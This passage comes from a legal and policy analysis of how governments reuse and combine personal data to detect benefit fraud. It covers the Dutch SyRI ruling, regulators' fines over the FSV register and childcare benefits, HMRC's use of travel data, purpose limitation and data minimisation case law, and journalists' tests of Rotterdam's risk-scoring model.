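Other Dutch rulings have also judged each kind of data and its legal basis separately. Bastiaans and colleagues mention a 2018 case in which the minister had requested a student's public transport check-in data to see whether the student qualified for the higher grant for people living away from their parents. The Central Appeals Tribunal found the intrusion justified. In 2017, however, the Supreme Court ruled that the tax administration needed a specific legal basis to collect number plate photographs systematically and use them for tax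 assessments.

The Hague court did not say how much data is too much. An agency that links two or three files and publishes its criteria can reasonably rely on the older rulings. Neither those rulings nor the SyRI judgment gives a clear answer for an agency that links eight files and discloses only some of its criteria.

### What the claimants did not get

The claimants won on their main point, but the Hague District Court dismissed or did not consider most of their other claims.

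| Claim or question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Striking down Section 64, on data sharing in alliances | Refused | Not contrary to Article 8 when viewed separately (6.110) |
| Disclosure of the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Refused | The administrative courts offer a procedure for this, and the ruling on SyRI does not create a duty to disclose (6.115) |
| Destruction of all SyRI data | Refused | Too general, and dependent on individual circumstances (6.117) |
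| Breach of tax secrecy in other data-sharing alliances | Refused | Insufficient substantiation (6.114) |
| Claims of the two writers | Inadmissible | No concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data (6.15) |
| Claims of the National Client Participation Council | Inadmissible | No legal personality (6.14) |
| Breach of specific GDPR articles, or of the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy | Not decided | Unnecessary after the finding on Article 8 (6.107) |

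SyRI's secrecy made it very hard for the writers to show that it had processed their data. The court admitted the other organisations because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the people they represent. Dommering (2020), who annotated the judgment for a leading series of Dutch law reports, observes that a case about the privacy of individuals therefore went ahead without any individual claimants. The judges never heard how a risk report had affected a particular person.

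The court also left open how Article 22 of the GDPR applied to SyRI. That article in principle bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The claimants argued that a risk report was such a decision and that removing false positives did not count as meaningful human involvement. The State denied this and argued that SyRI in any case met the conditions for the exceptions to the ban.

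The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on private life, even if no investigation followed, because of how long it stayed on file and how many bodies could use it (6.59). It took this effect into account under Article 8. It gave no opinion on whether a report was an automated decision or whether an exception applied (6.60).

The court also made no finding that SyRI had actually discriminated against anyone. It could hardly have done so without the indicators or any figures on the people SyRI had flagged.

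The court declared that Section 65 and Chapter 5a had no binding effect with respect to four of the organisations and the people whose interests they represent. One of the four, Privacy First, represents all Dutch citizens, so the declaration left hardly any room to keep using SyRI. But the court ordered the State only to pay €3,250.51 in costs, plus interest. Human Rights Watch and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) overstate what the court ordered when they describe an order to halt SyRI.

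The judgment did not undo past benefit decisions. According to Bastiaans and colleagues, someone who lost a benefit after an investigation that began with a SyRI report can ask the agency to reconsider. But a change in case law does not normally count as a new fact, so the agency can usually refuse unless a refusal would be evidently unreasonable. The agency can also argue that it based its decision on what the investigators found and not on the risk report.

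However, the investigation would not have happened without SyRI. Bastiaans and colleagues think a request is worth trying, and that a successful claimant might even get compensation for the intrusion, as people sometimes have after unlawful home visits. There may be very few such claimants, since the ministry knew of no investigations resulting from SyRI's reports in Capelle.

### The UN's intervention and the government's decision not to appeal

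Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had submitted a brief supporting the claimants, which Dommering thought was probably a first in Dutch litigation. In the brief, quoted by ASIL, Alston warned of "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court* reports that he therefore urged the judges to assess SyRI critically. His adviser Christiaan van Veen told The Correspondent that there was surprisingly little case law on digital government.

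Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Alston's brief probably influenced the outcome, but there is little evidence of this in the court's reasoning. The judges mention Alston when they summarise the argument that SyRI was discriminatory and stigmatising (6.92), but they found only a risk of this. The brief may have mattered more by showing them that the case was part of an international debate.

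State Secretary Van Ark announced on 23 April 2020 that the government would not appeal. In her letter to Parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), she emphasised that the court considered data analysis and algorithms legitimate tools against fraud. She also conceded that SyRI had not proved efficient, effective or useful to the agencies, and gave this as one reason for not appealing, although SyRI's poor results had not helped the claimants in court.

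The government lost little by giving up SyRI, because no projects were running and no agency had applied for a new one for some time. Van Ark promised not to consider new requests, but she wanted to develop a replacement with better safeguards. Risk-based checks and the intervention teams were to continue. She added that the meaning of the right to privacy for new technologies was not yet fully settled. The government gave up the chance to have a higher court clarify it when it decided not to appeal.

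In May the claimants wrote to the cabinet about a bill that would give other data-sharing partnerships a legal basis. The letter, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), opens with the judgment and the government's decision not to appeal.

### How lawyers judged the reasoning

The most technical criticism concerns how the judges interpreted Article 8 of the Convention. They started from the rule that the EU's Charter must protect people at least as much as the Convention does, and then also used EU data protection principles to interpret the Convention.

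Dommering calls this circular. In his view, the Convention and EU law are separate legal orders, and extra protection in EU law does not raise the Convention's minimum. He would have preferred the judges to rule that the SyRI legislation also violated the EU Charter and the principles of the GDPR.

Appelman and colleagues make much the same objection, but they can see why the judges relied on the Convention. Dutch lawyers are used to it, and it is more flexible than the GDPR. Applying the GDPR directly would have meant a more technical analysis, and possibly questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

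The objection probably makes no difference to the outcome in the Netherlands, where EU law applies anyway and the parties had accepted that it overlaps with the Convention. It matters more in a country that has signed the Convention but is outside the EU, because its government could dispute that overlap.

Appelman and colleagues also criticise the court's treatment of discrimination. They welcome its attention to poverty and immigration background, but regret that it discussed these as a matter of transparency instead of under Article 14 of the Convention, which prohibits discrimination. This approach could suggest that discrimination is a technical fault that better information can fix. Publishing SyRI's indicators, for example, would have shown whether a foreign birthplace raised someone's risk score, but would not have settled whether the State may investigate poor districts and not rich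 ones.

The same writers consider the finding on safeguards "entirely justified", because no independent body assessed whether it was proportionate to link so much data. Dommering defends the court against members of Parliament who complained that judges were deciding political questions. He replies that the Dutch Constitution makes such treaties binding. In his view, politicians still set the direction, but they have to observe basic privacy rules more carefully.

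### How much weight the judgment has

The SyRI judgment is final, but it came from a court of first instance, so other courts, Dutch or foreign, do not have to follow it. They may still find its reasoning persuasive. Alston called the ruling "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow" in a UN statement reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), which is too strong in the formal sense. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment reveals little about fraud detection systems in general, because the judges tied it so closely to the circumstances of the case.

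One of those circumstances is that SyRI had several weaknesses at once. The Hague judges considered them "in conjunction" (6.86), so we cannot tell which of them would have been enough on its own. Suppose another government links just as many files, but publishes its indicators and has an independent body approve each project. Its lawyers could argue that the SyRI judgment does not apply. A claimant could reply that the amount of data is still excessive, and would also find some support in the judgment.

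Bastiaans and colleagues warn that anyone hoping for a checklist of safeguards may be disappointed. They would have liked the judges to be able to give the legislature specific instructions for repairing the law, but Dutch civil procedure does not provide for this.

The judgment had influence beyond its legal force. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* describes SyRI as a key incident in the Dutch public sector's struggle with algorithmic systems. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, a supporter's account, reports that the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of similar local systems. It also mentions that the tax administration stopped using a fraud detection system, but this followed investigations by the data protection authority and may have had little to do with the judgment.

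## Purpose limitation: when data collected for one task may be used to check benefits

The Hague court accepted SyRI's purpose clause and objected to other parts of the law, so its judgment gives little guidance on when an agency may use old data for a new task. The GDPR has more detailed rules on how specific the original purpose must be, when a new purpose is compatible with it, and when consent or a law can permit reuse for an incompatible purpose.

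### What counts as a specified purpose

In 2013 the EU's data protection regulators jointly advised that a purpose must be precise enough to show which uses of the data it covers and which it rules out. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applied this standard in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), its report on the FSV, a register of suspected tax and benefit fraud at the Dutch tax administration, which also paid several benefits.

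The tax administration had written down five purposes before it began. They included "registering fraud signals", "showing trends" and collecting "management information and possibly other relevant information". The regulator found all five too vague, partly because they described activities rather than aims. Staff who read "registering fraud signals" could not tell what the registration was for, so they could not tell which facts belonged in the register.

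A purpose such as "choosing which childcare benefit claims an inspector will check this year" would be much easier to apply. It covers using a tip that a parent has invented childcare hours to choose which claims to check, but not using it to decide how to collect the parent's tax debts.

### How to judge whether a new purpose is compatible

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for an agency to consider. The table applies them to two ways of reusing data about the invented claimant Ms Visser.

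| Factor | Using the tax office's wage data to pre-fill her claim | Using a municipal debt counsellor's notes to look for an undeclared partner |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both tasks depend on her income | Weak, since the counsellor was helping her pay her bills |
| Context of collection | Her employer has to report her wages, and she knows it | She asked for help and expected confidentiality |
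| Nature of the data | A few financial figures | Details of her private life, perhaps including her health |
| Consequences for her | She can correct a wrong figure before it affects her payments | A home visit, and possibly a demand for repayment |
| Safeguards | The benefit office receives only the figures it needs | Few, if inspectors can read all the notes |

The wage data would probably pass the test, and the counsellor's notes would probably fail. Many cases are less clear, and the GDPR does not specify how much weight each factor has. The agency that wants to reuse the data also makes the assessment, so it might get no outside review until someone complains. The assessment is necessary even if one municipality employs both the counsellor and the benefit inspector, because the test compares purposes, not organisations.

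### When a law can authorise the reuse

An agency does not need to show that reusing data is compatible with the original purpose if EU or national law provides for the reuse. That law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests in Article 23(1) of the GDPR, which include preventing crime, important financial interests of the state, and social security. Checking benefits will therefore almost always count as a valid aim, so a challenger has to argue that the law is unnecessary or disproportionate.

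A law may also restrict people's rights, such as the right to know where an agency got their data. Article 23(2) requires that law to include, where relevant, specific provisions on matters such as the categories of data, safeguards against abuse and storage periods.

In *Bara* (C-201/14), the EU's Court of Justice examined a law that lacked such detail. The Romanian tax authority had sent the national health insurance fund data on the declared income of Smaranda Bara and many other self-employed people, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions. They objected that the fund was using their data for a different purpose without telling them or getting their consent.

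Romanian law allowed public bodies to send the fund personal data so that it could determine who was insured. But those data covered identity and address, not income, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing* (2015). The two bodies had settled the details in a protocol between themselves. The Court ruled that they should have informed people in advance, and that only legislation could restrict this duty. According to the case note *Determining the scope of exemptions from data subjects' rights*, the ruling means that a non-public protocol is not a legislative measure.

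*Bara* is less helpful on purpose limitation, because the Court did not decide whether collecting health contributions was compatible with taxing income. It based its ruling on the duty to inform people under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Article 14(5)(c) of the GDPR now exempts the receiving body from that duty if a law expressly provides for the transfer and adequately protects people's interests. Romania could therefore have largely solved the problem by naming income data in its statute.

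### Why "combating fraud" excludes so little

A purpose such as "combating fraud" can meet all these requirements while ruling out few uses of the data. SyRI's clause, which named the areas of law where agencies would look for abuse, passed as sufficiently specific. An agency can also state on its claim forms that it collects data to pay benefits and prevent fraud. Later fraud checks then serve one of the original purposes, so the agency does not have to consider the factors in Article 6(4). If another body holds the data, Parliament can authorise the transfer in the interest of social security.

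Suppose the purpose is instead "finding people who receive housing benefit as single tenants but live with a partner". An inspector cannot use that purpose to search for undeclared savings, and a judge can ask whether each type of record helps to find partners. The drawback is that agencies do not know in advance which kinds of abuse they will find, and Parliament cannot pass a new law for each.

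A law can set a broad aim and require a narrower purpose for each project. The SyRI decree required a concrete aim for each project, but no independent body checked whether the data fitted that aim.

### The Dutch fraud blacklist

FSV illustrates what happens when staff have no clear purpose to follow. The tax administration introduced it in November 2013. Each entry, called a signal, contained a citizen number, several fields, a large free-text space and sometimes an attachment, such as an email or a photo. Signals came from sources including anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the tax administration's own fraud detection algorithms.

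The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that departments used the register in different ways. The benefits department recorded only signals that seemed worth investigating, and added the results. The departments for private individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses recorded all signals from outside, but usually not the results, so a suspicion could remain in the register after an investigation had disproved it. For a time, staff in two departments also ticked a box marked "fraud" before any investigation had established it.

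Employees then consulted these entries for other tasks, including setting fines, collecting debts and building risk models for businesses. The number of employees with access grew from 560 to over 5,000, and in 2019 the tax administration concluded that 3,700 of them did not need it. The administration had a seven-year storage limit but deleted nothing until it switched FSV off on 27 February 2020, when some signals were 20 years old.

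In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the regulator fined the Minister of Finance €3.7 million. It counted more than 540,000 signals about over 270,000 people, including hundreds of minors. The government listed the six parts of the fine in a letter to the Tweede Kamer:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis | €1,000,000 |
| Unspecified purposes | €750,000 |
| Inaccurate data | €750,000 |
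| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Failure to consult the data protection officer during the impact assessment | €450,000 |
| Storing data for too long | €250,000 |

The largest fine was for keeping the FSV register without an adequate legal basis. Dutch tax and benefit statutes allow officials to collect data for supervision in specific cases, but the regulator considered them too imprecise to justify a separate, permanent register of this size. It also found FSV disproportionate, partly because its purposes were unclear, and thought the tax administration could have managed without it or with a more limited system. The minister accepted these findings.

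From 1998 to 2018, tax administration staff also used a system similar to FSV called RAM, which combined tax, benefit, customs and fraud data, including data from FSV. Users could select people by almost any criterion, for purposes ranging from criminal investigation to business management. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 9 juli 2025 met kenmerk 2025-002145* (2025) gives a rough estimate of half a million selections. The regulator could not establish how many people these selections had affected, because the tax administration had not recorded this systematically.

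The regulator also reviewed a procedure that the tax administration still uses to give staff data on people's wages, debts, cars and relatives. The instructions forbid staff to use the procedure for risk selection, and the request form forbids passing benefit data to outside bodies. The regulator rated the risk as high despite these bans, but an explicit ban is easier for an employee to follow than a purpose such as "showing trends".

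### Nationality data in childcare benefit

In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Part of the affair involved nationality. The benefits department had a good reason to record it, since parents qualify for the benefit only if they are Dutch or are foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands.

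But the department also used nationality to decide whom to check. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator in its risk model was whether an applicant was Dutch. A self-learning algorithm scored all applications every month, and staff reviewed the 100 with the highest scores.

Staff also looked up people's nationality when they investigated organised fraud, including in all 213 searches between May 2018 and February 2019. In 2014, after a fraud signal, they had searched for every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. The department also continued to store the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, although a second nationality made no difference to their entitlement.

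Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the minister €2.75 million for these three practices. It ruled that the processing was unnecessary and that the risk model and the fraud searches were also discriminatory. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the fines for those two were higher because of the discrimination. The decision was not based on purpose limitation, although the department had clearly used old data for new purposes.

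Purpose limitation might have been a weaker ground, because the department could have argued that checking claims is closely linked to deciding them, so the new use was compatible. That argument does not show that using nationality was necessary. A French baker registered in Utrecht can qualify just as a Dutch baker can, so knowing that an applicant is not Dutch does not settle whether the claim is correct. The regulator noted that the model could have used a more precise indicator that combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit.

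### British travel records and child benefit

The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), prepared much more carefully to reuse data. It wanted to find parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The Home Office had passenger data that airlines must supply under immigration law. By 2023 the two departments had identified the Digital Economy Act as a legal basis for sharing this data. The Act required a pilot, and a cross-government board reviewed the plan.

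The Home Office warned that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. Airlines send the data before departure, so they include people who then miss the flight or cancel the trip. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, describes how HMRC dealt with this problem in the pilot and then stopped doing so.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and removed 12% of the matches because the claimants seemed to be working in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 people and immediately suspended their payments. It found 61% of them ineligible, so despite the payroll check it had suspended payments to many families who were entitled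 to them.

HMRC dropped this check before it expanded the exercise in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period was nevertheless consistent with the data-sharing agreement.

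By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Some had cancelled a trip, and others had flown out and come back by ferry or train. People from Northern Ireland had returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, where no airline recorded them. The longer period also made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

HMRC's chief executive gave newer figures in a letter to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible. The number of ineligible claimants may still be slightly too high, because HMRC's process was to end payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been entitled.

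The missing payroll check explains only part of the lower success rate. When the National Audit Office included the people whom that check removed, it calculated that 54% of the matches in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes this difference to its decision, once problems emerged, to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. That decision probably also helped some ineligible people keep their benefit.

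Claimants had to supply a lot of new data to correct the old. HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor, so a parent who had not used a plane ticket could end up sending HMRC medical information. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

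HMRC had a specified purpose and a legal basis, but these did not make the data suitable. A passenger list can accurately record who intended to fly and still be poor evidence of where those people live. The factors in Article 6(4) do not directly cover this problem, but other rules do by requiring data to be accurate and adequate for the purpose. The board that approved the data sharing was not responsible for HMRC's later checks, and HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes before the final approval.

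HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a payroll check, and now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. According to Marks, almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by late July were ineligible. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it estimated in 2024, and is considering using travel data from a longer period to make up some of the difference.

### The administrations' case for reuse

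HMRC had good reasons to look for another source of data. After a parent claims child benefit for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. HMRC overpaid an estimated £270 million in child benefit through fraud and error in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, mostly because people had not reported a change in their circumstances. Its older checks largely missed people who had moved abroad without telling HMRC.

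HMRC considered the alternative of asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would mean regular forms for 6.9 million families, most of whom have nothing to report. The rollout affected fewer than 1% of them, but the consequences for those families were much more serious than an extra form.

Finding errors early also helps claimants who made an honest mistake. At the 2026–27 Child Benefit rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, a parent who moves abroad and forgets to tell HMRC owes about £350 after three months and about £7,000 after five years.

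These arguments support some kinds of reuse more than others. Pre-filling income declarations, as in France, reduces paperwork and lets claimants correct the figures before they affect a payment. HMRC's first rollout created more paperwork for the people it selected, and they could correct the record only after their payments had stopped. HMRC could have used the same travel data to send them a short question before stopping payments.

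The National Audit Office (NAO) urged HMRC not to let this experience deter it from innovating. The NAO had previously found that public bodies struggle to share data to tackle fraud even when the law allows it, and that data-sharing agreements can take years to negotiate.

### Britain's new rules on reuse

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes some reuse easier. Section 71, which amends the purpose limitation rule in the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath's guide *Data Use and Access Act 2025*.

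Under the new wording, in the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*, a body compares a new use with the purposes for which "the controller collected the data", whether from the person or from someone else. On a plain reading, HMRC would therefore compare any further use of travel data with its own purpose in obtaining the data, not the Home Office's. The Home Office would still have to justify giving HMRC the data.

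The Act also lists cases in which a new purpose automatically counts as compatible. According to Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data Use and Access Act*, these include reuse with consent, reuse for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, and reuse for the purposes in a new Annex 2. Annex 2 includes detecting and preventing crime. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that there is less need for a traditional compatibility assessment in these cases.

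This could give a benefit office a reason to describe its checks as fraud detection, because fraud, unlike an honest mistake, is a crime. But the office often cannot tell at the start whether it is dealing with fraud or a mistake.

The Act states that compatibility alone does not make reuse lawful, so a body still needs a legal ground. After the British regulator updated its guidance in March 2026, the law firm RPC advised businesses in *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) to define their purposes more tightly and document their assessments. The new rules would probably have made little difference to HMRC's first rollout, which already had a legal basis in the Digital Economy Act.

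### "Routine use" in the United States

The US Privacy Act of 1974 also relies on compatibility, but it has no list of factors like the one in Article 6(4) of the GDPR and leaves more of the definition to the agency. It generally prohibits a federal agency from disclosing someone's records without their written consent. One exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies publish their routine uses in the Federal Register.

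Publishing a routine use does not make it compatible. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collecting information and the purpose of disclosing it. This standard still leaves room for dispute when an agency's stated purpose is to prevent fraud.

Lawsuits over food aid are testing these limits. In May 2025 the US Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over data on everyone who had applied for or received food aid since January 2020, including Social Security numbers. The states had collected these data to decide who qualified. The department wanted to look for fraud and improper payments, but its published list of routine uses also let it share records with other agencies for law enforcement. Aid recipients and privacy advocates sued that month. A coalition of states sued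 in July, worried that the government would use the data for immigration enforcement.

In October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from withholding food-aid funds from those states over their refusal. The judge relied mainly on confidentiality rules in the food-aid statute, so the order did not settle how broad a routine use can be. But it suggests that a specific ban on disclosure in a benefit law can protect claimants better than a general requirement of compatibility.

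In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Weidinger (2026) wants the government to extend data linking to both permanent programmes and the temporary ones that Congress creates in recessions. Weidinger cites the Labor Department's admission that 36% of payments in a pandemic unemployment scheme were improper. That is a strong argument for checking claims better, but it does not show that agencies outside the benefit system need the data.

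### The French suit over police data

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a court challenge on 12 November to the exchange of data between French police and family benefit offices. They share the data through local anti-fraud committees, whose members also include the health insurer and the employment agency. The group says the police prompt several thousand benefit checks a year and do not have to give reasons for their suspicion.

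Information can also pass from police files to benefit inspectors. A former inspector told the group that colleagues commonly phoned police contacts to ask what the files contained about a claimant, and arranged a formal transfer afterwards. The inspectors were especially interested in details in police reports about the claimant's family and work. When they suspected a woman was not living alone, they might note the number plates outside her home and ask the police who owned the cars.

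If this account is accurate, the exchange would be hard to defend as compatible reuse. Police files include information from people who reported crimes as victims. A woman who reports a burglary has to say who was at home, and does not expect a benefit inspector to read her answer. If such exchanges became widely known, some claimants might avoid reporting crimes.

The government is therefore likely to rely on legislation. One article of the French social security code lets judicial authorities pass on signs of fraud they find in any judicial proceedings. Another lets social security bodies exchange "all useful information and documents" in the search for fraud. La Quadrature du Net is challenging both articles and the protocols that are supposed to regulate the exchange. It says the protocols leave the agencies free to share whatever they want.

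*Bara* partly supports the group, because the Court of Justice did not accept a protocol as a substitute for legislation that defines the data. The French government can reply that its law openly authorises the exchange, whereas the Romanian law did not cover income data. The French courts would then have to decide whether "all useful information" sufficiently describes what an inspector may obtain from the police.

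## Data minimisation: deciding which data a score may use

Under data minimisation, data must be more than "useful", the word in the French social security code, because almost any fact about a claimant could slightly improve a guess about their claim. To apply "adequate, relevant and necessary" properly, an office must assess each item of data separately. A list of categories, such as SyRI's 17, is too coarse for this.

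Suppose an office wants to find housing benefit claims that leave out the earnings of an adult child. It could ask the following about each item of data:

- Does the item relate to a rule on who qualifies or how much they receive? The wages of Ms Visser's son do, but his school record does not.
- Does it make the score more accurate? The son's age may add nothing once the office knows what he earns.
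- Would a less detailed version do? The office may need to know only whether he earned more than a certain amount, and not where he works.
- Does the office need it for everyone? Tenants without adult children at home have nothing to do with this check.

People disagree most about what makes a fact "relevant". A reasonable test is whether the office can explain how the fact could lead to a wrong payment. A statistician may use a looser test and accept any fact that correlates with incorrect claims. But with hundreds of variables, some will correlate by chance, and others because inspectors have looked harder at certain groups. A strict lawyer might accept only facts that appear in the benefit rules, which would exclude a claimant's failure to answer reminders, even though it suggests that her file may be out of date.

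### A power to request data does not make all of it necessary

In case C-175/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much data an authority may demand. A Latvian company ran a website for classified advertisements. *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales* (Barbey, 2022) explains that people selling a second-hand car there had to give information such as their name and telephone number, the make and model, the chassis number and the price. The tax authority once had access to these data, but the company ended that access and refused a request to restore it.

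The authority wanted access for an unlimited period or, failing that, monthly deliveries of data. It also set no limit on the amount of data or the number of people, according to Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities*. The company objected that the request was disproportionate and breached data minimisation. The authority's management rejected the complaint because tax legislation allowed such requests, and an administrative tribunal agreed, according to Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. The appeal court then referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

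In *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the CJEU held that a tax authority's request for taxpayer data from an online company had to comply with the GDPR's principles, including data minimisation, even though tax law gave the authority the power to make it. A tax authority may in principle require such data, but the data must be necessary for the specific purpose and cover no longer than that purpose strictly requires (eucrim, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*). The Court also ruled out general and undifferentiated collection, and expected the authority to show that it had tried to keep the amount of data to a minimum.

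The ruling therefore distinguishes whether a law lets an agency ask for data from whether the agency needs all the data it asks for. Agencies often treat these as one question. If the Latvian authority was looking for undeclared car dealers, for example, it could have asked only about people who advertised more than a few cars a year, which would have kept someone selling the family car out of its files.

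The Court did not ban bulk requests, and it left the Latvian judges to decide whether this one went too far. The case concerned data from a private company, but data minimisation applies equally to data from public bodies, such as wage data that a benefit office gets from the tax authority.

### Whose records does the office need?

An office can also collect too much data by including too many people. Early in the pandemic, Italy paid self-employed people a "Covid bonus" of up to €1,000 a month. The anti-fraud unit of INPS, the Italian social security institute, found that five members of parliament and 2,000 regional or local politicians had claimed it. A newspaper reported this in August 2020, causing a public outcry, according to GRC World Forums.

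INPS had collected data on tens of thousands of politicians from public sources and compared them with data on applicants, according to the compliance website Conformally. The Italian data protection regulator, the Garante, accepted that such checks served a significant public interest, but fined INPS €300,000 in February 2021. The Garante's *Caso bonus Covid* gives four reasons: INPS failed to define criteria for handling the data of certain categories of applicants, used information the checks did not require, relied on incorrect or incomplete data, and assessed the privacy risks inadequately.

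The regulator objected that INPS had used unnecessary data about people whose applications it had already rejected. They had received no bonus, so INPS had no money to recover from them. INPS could have removed them before it compared the files, without weakening the check.

INPS also ran the comparison before it was clear whether holding political office affected a claim. In its reply to the fine, INPS (2021) mentioned that the labour ministry had only later indicated that people with allowances equivalent to employment income did not qualify. The institute maintained that it had used no sensitive data, called the decision and the fine excessive, and warned that mass checks would now be difficult. But the regulator had not objected to mass checks as such. If INPS had waited for the ministry's answer and compared only the people it had paid, it would have avoided at least two of the four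 criticisms.

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, also processes data about people who have not claimed benefits. Danish law lets the agency collect information on claimants' household members without their consent, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). Amnesty reports that the agency has up to 60 models for selecting claimants to check. One of these, "Really Single", is used to find claimants who may have an undeclared partner, based partly on "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns.

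UDK told Amnesty that its collection and merging of personal data had a legal basis. It can also point to the benefit rules. Several Danish benefits depend on whether the claimant lives alone or on what other household members earn, and an agency cannot check this without some data on the other people at the address.

That justifies some of the data, but the Latvian case shows that a legal basis does not make all of it necessary. To find an undeclared partner, an agency might need to know that a claimant and an unrelated adult have moved together from one address to another. It would need a separate reason to examine the other adult's citizenship or place of birth. A grandmother who lives with her daughter's family may have an "atypical" living pattern, but that is not evidence that she has a partner.

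### Rotterdam's 315 variables

The judges in the SyRI case were concerned about how many agencies pooled their files. Rotterdam's welfare model used only the city's own records, with no links to other files, according to Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, but it still had 315 variables. One of its two sources was the system for paying benefits. The other held information on claimants' search for work, including their skills and personal qualities.

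The city developed the model with the consultancy Accenture and introduced it in 2017. The city used it to score about 30,000 people on social assistance and investigated those with the highest scores, on average about 1,000 a year. The model contained 500 decision trees. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the previous ones, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1.

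The details are public because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent almost two years asking authorities for such systems. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it the model and the code. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city refused to release the records used to train the model, but it sent charts of them and accidentally left the records themselves, without names, in the charts' source code.

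The variables included age, gender, district, the length of the claimant's last relationship, how many times she had emailed the city, and whether she played sport. Fifty-four of them were caseworkers' judgements, such as how well a claimant could convince and influence others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED, describes how the software converted any written comment from a caseworker to 1 and an empty field to 0. It therefore treated "shows desire to achieve results" the same as "shows no desire to achieve results".

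This conversion removes the comments' meaning, so it fails the requirement that data be adequate, whether or not the comments should be used at all. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model used their notes. If Ms Visser's caseworker had written that she was keen to work full-time, the note could have changed her risk score without the caseworker knowing. The city also did not know what the code 0 for native language meant, although about half the people in the training records had it.

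### How the journalists tested the variables

Lighthouse Reports tested how each variable affected the scores. To test gender, it made two copies of the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran the model on both, keeping all other data the same. People were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold when listed as women as when listed as men.

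About 20 variables concerned language. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, those with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold. Changing only whether people had met the Dutch language requirement made them more than 1.5 times as likely to exceed it, so deleting that variable would have left much of the effect of language in place.

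Parenthood shows the same problem. Parents appeared among the high scorers at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the difference apparently came from other facts that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

These tests show how much a variable changes the score, but not whether it makes the score more accurate. To find that out, the journalists needed to know which people in the records had been overpaid, but the city refused to tell them, citing privacy. They therefore could not rule out that some groups with higher scores also had more incorrect claims. The records were also unrepresentative, although repeating the tests on artificial records produced mostly similar results.

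Age was the most important variable, with nearly three times the influence of the next. The model gave young people higher scores. But only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Even if age is relevant in principle, 52 people are a poor basis for estimating its effect in a model with 315 variables.

### Which variables would have been acceptable?

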